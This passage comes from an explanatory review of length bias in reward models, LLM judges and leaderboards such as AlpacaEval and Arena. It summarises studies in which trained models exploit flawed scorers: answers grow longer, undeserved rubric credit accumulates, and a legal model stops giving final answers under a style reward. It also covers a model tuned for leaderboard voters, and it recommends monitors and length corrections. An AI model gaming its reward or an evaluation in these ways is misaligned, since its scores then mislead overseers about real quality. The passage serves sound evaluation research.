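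|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 50% | 203, 50% | 59, 50% |
| Learned reward | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of eight | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. Each win rate is based on 500 questions, so its standard error is about 2 percentage points, and differences of 1 or 2 points could easily be chance. The learned rewards therefore had no detectable benefit over rewarding length alone.

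This conclusion depends on the judges, which were simulated annotators built from OpenAI models of the time. If they favoured long answers, rewarding length would raise the win rate whether or not the answers improved. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and the longest-of-eight comparison partly addresses it. On WebGPT, the longest of eight averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of comparisons, while the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56 per cent. On RLCD, the longest of eight was again longer, and its win rate was 12 points lower. Judges that chose the longer text would have given the longest of eight the higher win rate in both cases. On Stack, the lengths and win rates were too close for the comparison to help.

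Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive text, so the model reached the target length by writing more descriptively. On WebGPT and RLCD, runs without the penalty produced much longer answers that won less often, which fits this explanation. But those answers also averaged more than the target length, so they may have won less often because they were too long.

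The comparison rules out a judge that responds only to length, but the judge may still favour descriptive, thorough-sounding answers whether or not they help the reader. No humans rated the answers in this experiment. Anyone who repeats it should first run the judge on expansion pairs and include human ratings or questions with checkable answers.

### Length growth with newer reward models

Newer reward models often show a much weaker length bias on static tests. For example, *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that the correlation between length and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B's reward averaged only 0.13 among answers to the same open question. An evaluator might reasonably expect training a system against this model to have little effect on length.

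In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models against the scorer for 400 steps of GRPO, and the models' answers roughly doubled in length. LLM judges evaluated the models on two question sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. The Arena-Hard score is not corrected for length, while the AlpacaEval score is a length-controlled win rate.

| Model | Arena-Hard score | Arena-Hard tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval tokens |
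|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |

For the smaller model, the uncorrected score rose by 19 points while the length-controlled win rate fell by 6. A developer who looked at only one of these measures could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training. The two tests also use different questions, so the correction for length may not explain the whole disagreement. The larger model improved on both measures, but by much less on the length-controlled one.

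Most of the extra text was unnecessary even for the uncorrected score. When Li and colleagues included length in the reward, the smaller model scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard with answers averaging 1,377 tokens, and its corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose to 44.1.

*Reward Bias Substitution* used the same reward model and algorithm as Li and colleagues but found almost no growth in answer length. Over 600 steps, the answers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 192 tokens to an average of 204 across four runs. The experiments used different starting models and questions, and they also differed in two settings that directly affect length. *Reward Bias Substitution* limited answers during training to 256 tokens, so the average could not have doubled from 192, whereas Li and colleagues allowed 4,096. Its penalty for moving away from the starting model was also 20 times as large.

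Neither study varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the difference is unknown. But the comparison shows that length growth depends on the whole training set-up, not just the reward model. A trial with a low token limit can make a reward model look safe when it would encourage much longer answers in full training, so the trial should use the limit and penalty planned for full training.

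Some developers plan for growth in answer length when they design the reward. According to *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Nano model with a reward that adjusted for each answer's length relative to other answers to the same question and gave a conciseness bonus to answers of sufficient quality.

### Training a legal model on style

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, also used a reward that ignored correctness. They trained Qwen3-8B to answer legal questions with a reward based entirely on style:

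reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

Sahoo and Shenk counted the citations, jargon terms and words in each answer and expressed each count as a number of standard deviations above or below the original model's average, capped at 3. They instructed the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" and recorded whether this final answer was correct, but did not use its correctness in training. After 476 steps, they tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 legal tasks.

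| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Answers in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

The average reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 during training, but correctness stayed close to zero. Sahoo and Shenk scored correctness as +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.

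The fall in accuracy came almost entirely from missing answers. The model answered 10.9 per cent of questions and got 65.7 per cent of those right, giving an overall accuracy of 7.2 per cent. The apparent improvement in accuracy when it did answer is based on only about 35 responses. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 54 to 20 per cent, with only five answers after training. The experiment can't show whether the model became worse at legal reasoning, especially since its accuracy before training was no better than guessing.

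Answers could disappear because responses were cut off at 256 tokens, or about 193 words. The reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words, or roughly 400 tokens. The average response grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. Because the instructions put the answer at the end, a response that hit the limit too early lost its answer, and the reward did not fall.

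Length had the smallest weight of the three features. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 67 words, so the growth from 107 to 193 words added only about 0.4 to the reward, less than a fifth of its total rise. The rest must have come mostly from citations and jargon. A feature can therefore cause most of the damage even if it adds little to the score.

Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to avoid committing itself. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model that never answers earns at least as much reward as one with the same style that does. The proof does not show that training would lead a model to stop answering, because a long response with an answer at the end could earn just as much if there were room for it. Testing the trained model with a higher token limit could separate the two explanations. If answers returned, the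 limit was the cause, and if the model still finished without answering, it had learned not to commit. Sahoo and Shenk leave this test to future work.

The study used one model, one training run and a deliberately poor reward, so the size of the collapse is weak evidence about ordinary reward models. It does show that a length reward and a token limit can together remove the most important part of an answer, even when each seems harmless on its own.

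### Why reward and quality part company

A judge's score for an answer consists of its true quality, a bias and random noise, in the simple model of *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

score = true quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking, in this account, means that the average bias grows during training. Quality can grow at the same time, so the answers don't necessarily get worse at first. In the opening section's invented example, a biased judge's score and the true quality both rose until answers reached 200 words, after which only the score kept rising.

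Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar pattern in a 2022 study, which Sahoo and Shenk summarise. As the trained model moved further from its starting point, true reward rose, peaked and then fell, while the reward model's score kept rising. In the legal experiment, accuracy on the 84-question set fell from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 while the reward rose, with no initial period of improvement.

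Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a clearer peak when they used LLM judges with rubrics to train a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At each checkpoint, they calculated the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by importance, that the training judge had accepted but all three judges on a separate panel rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed below 30 per cent and did not trend upwards.

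On HealthBench, which neither the training judges nor the panel scored, the medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. The quality of the scorer therefore affects both how much training helps and how long it keeps helping.

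About a fifth of the undeserved credit came from text that was on the right topic but did not make the required point. Longer answers offer more chances for this kind of mistake. The rubrics themselves caused a second problem, which even a strong judge did not prevent. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, in this experiment, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, while judges without one preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent.

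These rubrics mostly rewarded including particular points, such as the fact that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. The trained model included more of these points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues link this decline to longer answers that contained more claims, though their evidence is correlational.

Whether optimisation eventually does harm depends partly on how common extreme errors are in the scorer, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved. Maier, Maier and David (2025) summarise their result and later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. Let M be the measure, G the goal and ξ = M − G the error. The proofs examine how the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring cases changes as selection becomes stricter. The result depends on whether G or ξ has the heavier tail, meaning that extreme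 values are more common.

- If the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores come mainly from very good cases, and optimisation stays useful.
- As the tail of the error becomes heavier than that of the goal, the correlation first approaches zero, so further optimisation is useless.
- With a still heavier error tail, the correlation becomes negative and further optimisation makes the results worse. In some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

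An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. A system writes 100,000 answers, and the scorer is accurate for all but 100 of them. The quality of the accurately scored answers is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other 100 repeat the same text in a loop. Their quality is −3, but the scorer gives them 7, which is higher than any other answer's score.

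| Answers selected by score | Looping answers among them | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | −3 |

Selecting the top 1 per cent of answers instead of the top 10 per cent improves quality, so a developer would have good reason to select even more strictly. But the next step selects only looping answers. A random sample of 100 answers would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing none of them, so an ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss the problem.

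Maier and colleagues argue that developers can't know in advance where this point lies, because nobody can write down the true goal completely. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it. The proofs give weaker support to claims about any particular training run, because they cover specific families of distributions and describe the limit of extreme selection. They also don't explain the reward's failure in the legal experiment, where the caps on each feature ruled out very large errors. The reward failed there because it gave no credit for a correct answer.

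The tail result is a practical reason to cap any bonus for length. If a scorer adds a fixed bonus for every word, its error keeps growing as the text gets longer. Capping the total bonus prevents very large errors from this source, though answers can still become much too long before they reach the cap.

### What to record during training

A developer should record answer length, the training score, an independent measure of quality, and the correlation between the score and that measure. Besides average length, the developer should track the share of answers that reach the token limit and the share that contain a final answer, either of which would have revealed the problem in the legal experiment. Sorting answers into length buckets at a few checkpoints, as Singhal and colleagues did, shows whether the score is rising among answers of similar length.

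*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a practical way to measure quality independently. Every 20 training steps, the current model answers a set of questions unlike those in training. The training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the answers. The developer tracks the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. According to *Rubric Dropout*, a fixed bias in either judge only shifts that judge's score curve, so it can't create or hide a growing gap.

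The effect of length bias on the score grows as answers get longer, so the bias is not fixed. If both judges add 2 points for every hundred words, lengthening an answer from 200 to 300 words raises both scores by 2 and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The second judge should therefore first pass a test with expansion pairs. Questions with checkable answers are better still, provided they resemble the task.

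Sahoo and Shenk measured the correlation between reward and correctness over a rolling window of 128. It stayed near zero throughout the run and ended at −0.02, so the developers could have seen from the start that the reward was unrelated to correctness. A correlation near zero is harder to interpret late in training, however. Once most responses contain no answer, almost all have the same correctness score, which leaves little variation for the reward to correlate with.

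A high correlation can also be misleading. If every answer gets 100 words longer and gains the same undeserved bonus, the correlation doesn't change, but the gap between the two scores grows. The developer therefore needs to measure both the correlation and the gap. Where possible, the developer should also calculate the correlation from answers to the same question, because training algorithms such as GRPO compare answers within a question.

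The metric a developer uses to monitor training should not depend on the same features as the reward. Sahoo and Shenk designed a separate score to detect responses that only looked expert, but it depended mostly on length. As responses grew towards the token limit, almost all of them scored near the maximum, and the score could no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends tracking at least confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside length, and repeating the trial with a second starting model of a different origin. The same scorer can have different effects on models with different writing habits.

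Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer calculates how much less probable those answers are under the model when the rubric is removed. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria. In their four training runs, the measure correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The check takes little compute and helps developers decide when to stop training, but it can't detect a bad rubric, because a model that learns to meet bad criteria will also do well on it.

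The training score is a poor guide to when to stop. In all four of those runs it peaked at or very near the last checkpoint, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The developer should keep the checkpoint that does best on the independent measure, and read a sample of its answers before using it.

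## Seeing how length changes a ranking of systems

A leaderboard ranks systems with one scorer. If that scorer favours long text, it can place a wordy system above a better one, as the worked example in the opening section showed. The amount of distortion depends on both the size of the bias and how much the systems differ in length. Systems that write about the same amount can keep their order even under a badly biased scorer, so an evaluator has to examine the ranking as well as the scorer.

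### How AlpacaEval ranks systems

AlpacaEval, which several of the experiments above used, is a well-documented example. Its 805 instructions come from five existing test sets, and its developers chose them to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early open chatbot. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares the system's answer with one from a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the system's answer is better. The system's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

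The developers first used AlpacaEval to compare versions of their own model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers randomised the order of the two answers but did not control for length, because people had shown similar biases in the data the developers analysed. That was defensible for an internal tool, but once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's preferences in ways that human readers would probably not have rewarded.

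The results below are from March 2024, and newer models have since overtaken the systems in them. Researchers still use AlpacaEval as a quick check on training experiments, as Li and colleagues did in 2026. Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, is more useful for comparing current commercial systems, and its operators were still adding new models in October 2026.

### Telling the same model to write more or less

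Dubois and colleagues gave six models three versions of each instruction: the standard version, one that added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and one that asked for the shortest answer that still contained all the necessary information. The first three columns of figures are raw win rates in per cent, and the last is calculated from them.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Relative spread |
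|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 38% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 24% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 35% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 23% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 15% |

With the detailed prompt, Claude 2.1 passes both the June 2023 GPT-4 and Mixtral at their standard prompts. Claude had trailed GPT-4 by only 0.1 points with the standard prompt, so passing it means little, but it had trailed Mixtral by 2.6 points. The standard error of a win rate near 20 per cent is at most about 1.4 points, so Claude's gain of 8.7 points is far too large to be chance.

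If every developer used the detailed prompt, most of Claude's advantage would disappear. Claude would score 24.4, slightly below Mixtral's 24.6, and would lead only GPT-4, by 1.2 points. A developer therefore gains from asking for more detail mainly while its rivals don't, and has to ask for it once they do. If they all ask for it, every system's answers will be longer and the ranking could end up much as it began.

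The last column illustrates Dubois and colleagues' statistic, gameability. It shows each system's relative spread, which is the standard deviation of its three win rates divided by their mean. For GPT-4 Turbo, the standard deviation is 17.2 and the mean is 45.7, so the relative spread is 38 per cent. The simple average of the column is 29 per cent, but Dubois and colleagues report 25 per cent for AlpacaEval in one place and 26 in another, so they probably normalised or averaged slightly differently.

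Dividing by the mean lets an evaluator compare strong and weak systems, but it can make small movements look important. Alpaca 7B moved by less than one percentage point but still has a spread of 15 per cent. A low gameability does not prove that a scorer is good, because a scorer that gave every system the same mark would have a gameability of zero.

A high value doesn't prove that the judge was wrong, either. In the votes described earlier, people also preferred detailed answers to GPT-4's ordinary ones, so some of these gains may be deserved. Dubois and colleagues instead object that readers assume a leaderboard compares models, but the prompt changes the score without changing the model.

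### Reading the order at equal length

Dubois and colleagues also used a regression on the judge's verdicts to estimate what each system's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. The table shows ten systems from the leaderboard of 19 March 2024. The earlier places are calculated from the published changes in rank. The lengths appear to be in characters, since the baseline's 2,049 corresponds to 363 words.

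| System | Average length | Raw win rate | Win rate at equal length | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1st → 1st |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | 2nd → 10th |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | 3rd → 11th |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 4th → 12th |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | 7th → 2nd |
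| Qwen1.5-72B-Chat | 1,549 | 26.5 | 36.6 | 9th → 4th |
| GPT-4, first listed version | 1,365 | 23.6 | 38.1 | 11th → 3rd |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 17th → 7th |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2 | 28.2 | 23rd → 14th |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 29th → 9th |

The three systems directly below the baseline all wrote longer answers than the baseline, and each fell eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote about half as much as the baseline, rose 20 places. Dubois and colleagues describe this as a gain for proprietary models and a loss for open ones trained on human feedback. But Qwen1.5, whose weights are public, rose five places with fairly short answers, so length seems to matter more here than whether a model is proprietary.

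A length-only baseline works for rankings too. For the 14 systems that rank just below GPT-4 Turbo after adjustment for length, average length has a rank correlation of 0.84 with the raw ranking and −0.19 with the adjusted one. The 0.84 overstates the link between length and raw rank across the whole leaderboard, because these systems were selected for high adjusted scores, so those that wrote briefly could qualify with lower raw scores. Length did less to help poor systems further down the leaderboard. Guanaco-13B, for example, averaged 1,774 characters but won only 3.5 per cent of the time.

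Guanaco-13B also shows why it helps to look at scores as well as ranks. It fell 12 places although its win rate changed by only half a point, because many weak systems had nearly equal scores. The fall of the three systems with long answers is more informative, because Claude 3 Opus went from about 6 points behind the first of them to about 10 points ahead.

### Why the leading open models wrote so much

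Dubois and colleagues note that open-model developers may have been optimising for AlpacaEval, and call the results "consistent with the hypothesis" that those models had exploited its length bias. The re-ranking can't support a stronger claim, because it shows which systems benefited from length but not whether their developers intended it.

Selection could produce long answers even if no one is aiming for length. If a developer tests ten equally good variants of a model and publishes the one with the highest score, a scorer with a length bias will tend to favour one of the wordier variants. The developer may see only that it scored best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores, though on a different leaderboard, Arena.

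A system can also select among its own answers. AlpacaEval listed an ordinary version of Samba-CoE-v0.2 and one that, judging by its name, kept the best of 16 answers. The second version's answers were 7 per cent longer, and its raw win rate was 5.2 points higher. At equal length, its lead was 3.9 points. Length may explain about a quarter of the gain, but most of it came from other features that affected the judge's choices.

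Another possible cause is the training material. A model trained on long example answers will tend to write long answers on any test. Preference training can also lengthen answers as a side effect, as the previous section's experiments showed. The names of all three systems that fell from the top four include PairRM, a model that ranks answers to the same question. If PairRM tends to rank longer answers higher, it could have lengthened these systems' answers even if their developers never looked at AlpacaEval.

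A developer's records of rejected variants would help to separate these explanations, as would the system's answers to questions unlike AlpacaEval's. A model that writes long answers only to instructions like the benchmark's is more likely to have been tuned for it, while one that writes long answers everywhere probably learned the habit from its data or reward. The distinction matters for judging the developer's conduct, but for a reader choosing a system, the score is inflated whichever explanation is right.

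### The same models before and after preference training

Systems from different companies differ in many ways besides answer length, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* makes a cleaner comparison by testing three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. DPO lengthened the answers by about 40 per cent.

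The paper scored each version twice, once with AlpacaEval and once with AdapAlpaca, the length-matched test introduced earlier. AlpacaEval always compares a version's answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers, while AdapAlpaca compares them with GPT-4 answers from the same length band.

| Model | Average length in words | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-matched win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before DPO | 204 | 3.60 | 5.84 |
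| 7B, after DPO | 283 | 8.33 | 9.04 |
| 13B, before DPO | 193 | 4.35 | 8.07 |
| 13B, after DPO | 277 | 10.82 | 13.17 |
| 70B, before DPO | 184 | 7.34 | 10.94 |
| 70B, after DPO | 267 | 15.67 | 17.90 |

Every model still improves when lengths are matched, so DPO did more than add words. In percentage points, 68 to 84 per cent of the original gain remains. This measure probably understates the role of length, because the length-matched scores start higher, where the same improvement in a model adds more points. On the log-odds scale, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, only 53 to 67 per cent of the gain remains.

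Matching lengths also reverses one comparison. On AlpacaEval, the 7B model with DPO beats the 70B model without it by 8.33 to 7.34, but the larger model wins by 10.94 to 9.04 when lengths are matched. The matched scores do not support the conclusion a developer might draw from the raw scores, that preference training can make up for a tenfold difference in size.

The matching is fairly coarse, because each band covers 200 words. GPT-4's answers average 146 words in the lowest band and 355 in the next. The 70B model's answers averaged 184 words before DPO and 267 after, so they may often have been longer than their matched opponents before training and shorter afterwards. If so, the matched figures slightly understate the gain from training. The judge was also GPT-4, so the remaining gain shows that GPT-4 preferred the new answers at similar lengths, but not that readers benefited.

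### Human votes as the standard

Benchmark developers often check an automatic ranking against people's votes. Dubois and colleagues use Chatbot Arena for this and call it a "silver standard" because they expect its voters to have biases of their own. On Chatbot Arena's website, a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates each system's strength from the votes. The project later became LMArena and has since shortened its name to Arena, as its operators announced in *LMArena is now Arena*.

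Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's raw ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's. A leaderboard can therefore agree closely with human voters even when one added sentence raises a model's score by 8.7 points. This is partly because the 38 models differed greatly in ability, and almost any reasonable scorer can distinguish very good systems from very poor ones. Arena's voters may also share the judge's preference for length, which would raise the correlation.

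The human votes in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* changed considerably with the length of the competing answer. Raters preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones 10.81 per cent of the time, but this rose to 29.56 per cent when the competing answer was of similar length. For detailed answers, matching the length lowered the figure from 61.61 to 56.02 per cent. Some of this effect is legitimate, because the longer answer usually contained more, but a human win rate therefore also depends on the length of the baseline.

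Arena's operators measured the effect on their own ranking in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They first expressed the difference in length between answers A and B as a proportion of their combined length,

d = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Because d is the difference in length divided by the combined length, 20 extra tokens count for much more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (|d| = 0.33) than when they have 500 and 520 (|d| = 0.02). The Bradley-Terry model includes a normalised version of d, along with similar measures for the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The fitted model estimates how much each feature moves the vote and excludes that effect from the systems' strengths.

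The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised measures have a standard deviation of 1, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong opponent would win about 56 per cent of votes. This modest advantage is enough to separate closely matched systems over thousands of votes.

Leaving length out of the model raised the coefficient for lists from 0.031 to 0.111. Leaving out the formatting measures instead raised the coefficient for length only slightly, from 0.249 to 0.267. Much of the apparent preference for lists was thus a preference for the longer answers that contained them. In Soumik's tests, several LLM judges instead favoured markdown more strongly than length, so an LLM judge that agrees with Arena overall may do so for partly different reasons.

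The table shows how the places of seven models changed in August 2024 when LMSYS controlled for length, for formatting, or for both.

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
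| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, five models tied for 6th place, including four in the table. When LMSYS controlled for length alone, their ranks ranged from 5th to 15th. The top model stayed first, and most changes were smaller than on AlpacaEval. The changes also depended on the prompts. On a subset of hard prompts, controlling for both length and formatting moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st and Grok-2 mini from 5th to 13th.

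These corrected ranks do not measure the substance of answers alone. LMSYS points out that the analysis is observational and that length may correlate with real quality. A step-by-step answer to a reasoning problem will be longer and may also be correct more often, and the correction can remove credit for both the length and the correctness. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate the effects better.

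### How Arena handles style now

Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of its rating model. The leaderboard history it published in 2026 has versions with and without style control for text, vision, search and document questions. In a post on votes from April to July 2025, LMArena (2025) described the style coefficients as fairly stable over time, which suggests that voters' preference for longer answers was not a temporary reaction to the chatbots of 2024.

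The effect varies by task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the operators noticed in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently, and they made the uncorrected ranking the default for search while they studied the difference. This implies that the corrected ranking was already the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 they added corrections for two more biases in a new kind of vote, one favouring the model on the left and the other favouring models from the same company as the model used earlier in the conversation.

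Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard of human votes that controls for length, formatting and loading time. Arena relies less on votes in its ranking of agents, which started in June 2026 and uses signals such as whether users download the resulting files or have to ask for another attempt. Length may influence these signals too, but a user who needs a working file has less reason to reward a long explanation.

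### A model tuned for the voters

Developers can tune models to please human voters as well as automatic judges. In April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to Arena under the name "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the publicly downloadable version to Arena and tightened their policies.

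The statement does not mention length, so the case is evidence of tuning for votes in general. To test for length specifically, an evaluator could use the released battles to count how often the experimental model's answer was longer, then compare its win rate in those battles with its win rate when both answers were about the same length. A large gap would suggest that length helped, though the longer answers might also have been better.

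Style control would remove only part of the advantage from this kind of tuning, because it subtracts the average effect of the features the operators chose to measure. A developer can still gain from the others. Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on the leaderboard had become more expressive, and extended the correction to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

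Arena's other rules deal with which model gets the score. Since September 2025, a model that Arena tested anonymously before its release carries a "preliminary" label until it has enough new votes. Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, limits the leaderboard to generally available models. These rules make it harder for a developer to win votes with one model and release another, but the developer can still release the same wordy model that won the votes.

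An evaluator therefore needs evidence other than preferences to tell whether a high rank reflects better answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. For a coding assistant, the evidence could be the share of programs that pass their tests, and for a medical one, the share of answers that include the required warnings. If a system leads in preference votes but not on these measures, and its lead shrinks when length is held equal, its rank is probably due in good part to how much it writes.

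## Correcting scores for length, and how corrections fail

An evaluator who finds that length distorts a score can act before the systems write, before or during judging, or after scoring. Every remedy involves an assumption about how much credit length deserves, so the evaluator should choose one that fits both the length policy and the kind of scorer.

| Remedy | When it acts | Best suited to |
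|---|---|---|
| A word limit in the instruction | Before writing | New tests whose instructions the evaluator controls |
| Reference answers of similar length | Before judging | Comparisons with one baseline that can write to order |
| Better prompts for the judge | During judging | Judges that make many mistakes of any kind |
| Regression with a length term | After judging | Leaderboards with many stored verdicts |
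| Calibration against average scores | After scoring | Reward models, which score each answer separately |
| A deduction for excess length | After scoring | Rubrics for tasks with a known useful length |

### Deriving the length-controlled win rate

Dubois and colleagues developed the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval. They treat length as a mediator, a factor through which the choice of system indirectly affects the verdict. They aim to remove this indirect effect and keep the system's direct effect.

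The first step is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that the judge prefers the system's answer to the baseline's is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−x), with x = m + φ · tanh(d/s) + ψ · γ.

Here m is the system's strength relative to the baseline, d is the length of the system's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The last term adjusts for the instruction's difficulty, where γ is that difficulty for the baseline and ψ measures how much it matters for this system.

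The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. The first few hundred extra words therefore affect x much more than later ones, and length can never change x by more than φ.

The second step is to set the length term to zero, as if both answers had the same length, and average the resulting probabilities over all the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of 1 / (1 + e^−(m + ψγ)).

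In an invented example, a system has m = −0.4 and φ = 1, and the instruction has γ = 0. If the system's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so x is 0.36 and the predicted win rate is 59 per cent. Without the length term, x is −0.4 and the win rate is 40 per cent, so the system loses to the baseline at equal length. Doubling the length difference to two standard deviations would raise the predicted win rate only from 59 to 64 per cent.

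The corrected score is still a win rate. A baseline compared with itself scores exactly 50 per cent, and swapping the two systems changes a score of 40 per cent to 60 per cent, because tanh(−d/s) = −tanh(d/s). Dividing a win rate by length would lose both properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the 805 instructions once, from all the systems together. They then fit the other three numbers separately for each system, so a new entry on the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores. φ therefore comes from comparing instructions on which a system wrote a lot relative to the baseline with those on which it wrote little. If the system wrote more where it had more to say, φ will include some of the value of the content.

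Other researchers have reused the method. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same three-term regression to its own evaluation. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) controls for the difference in word count when it measures judges' other preferences, because many features of an answer correlate with its length.

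### How well the correction worked

Dubois and colleagues asked six models for concise, standard and detailed answers. The previous section gave the raw win rates, and these are the rates after correction, in per cent. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Relative spread, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 38% → 9% |
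| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 24% → 1% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 | 35% → 18% |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 | 38% → 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 23% → 13% |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 15% → 17% |

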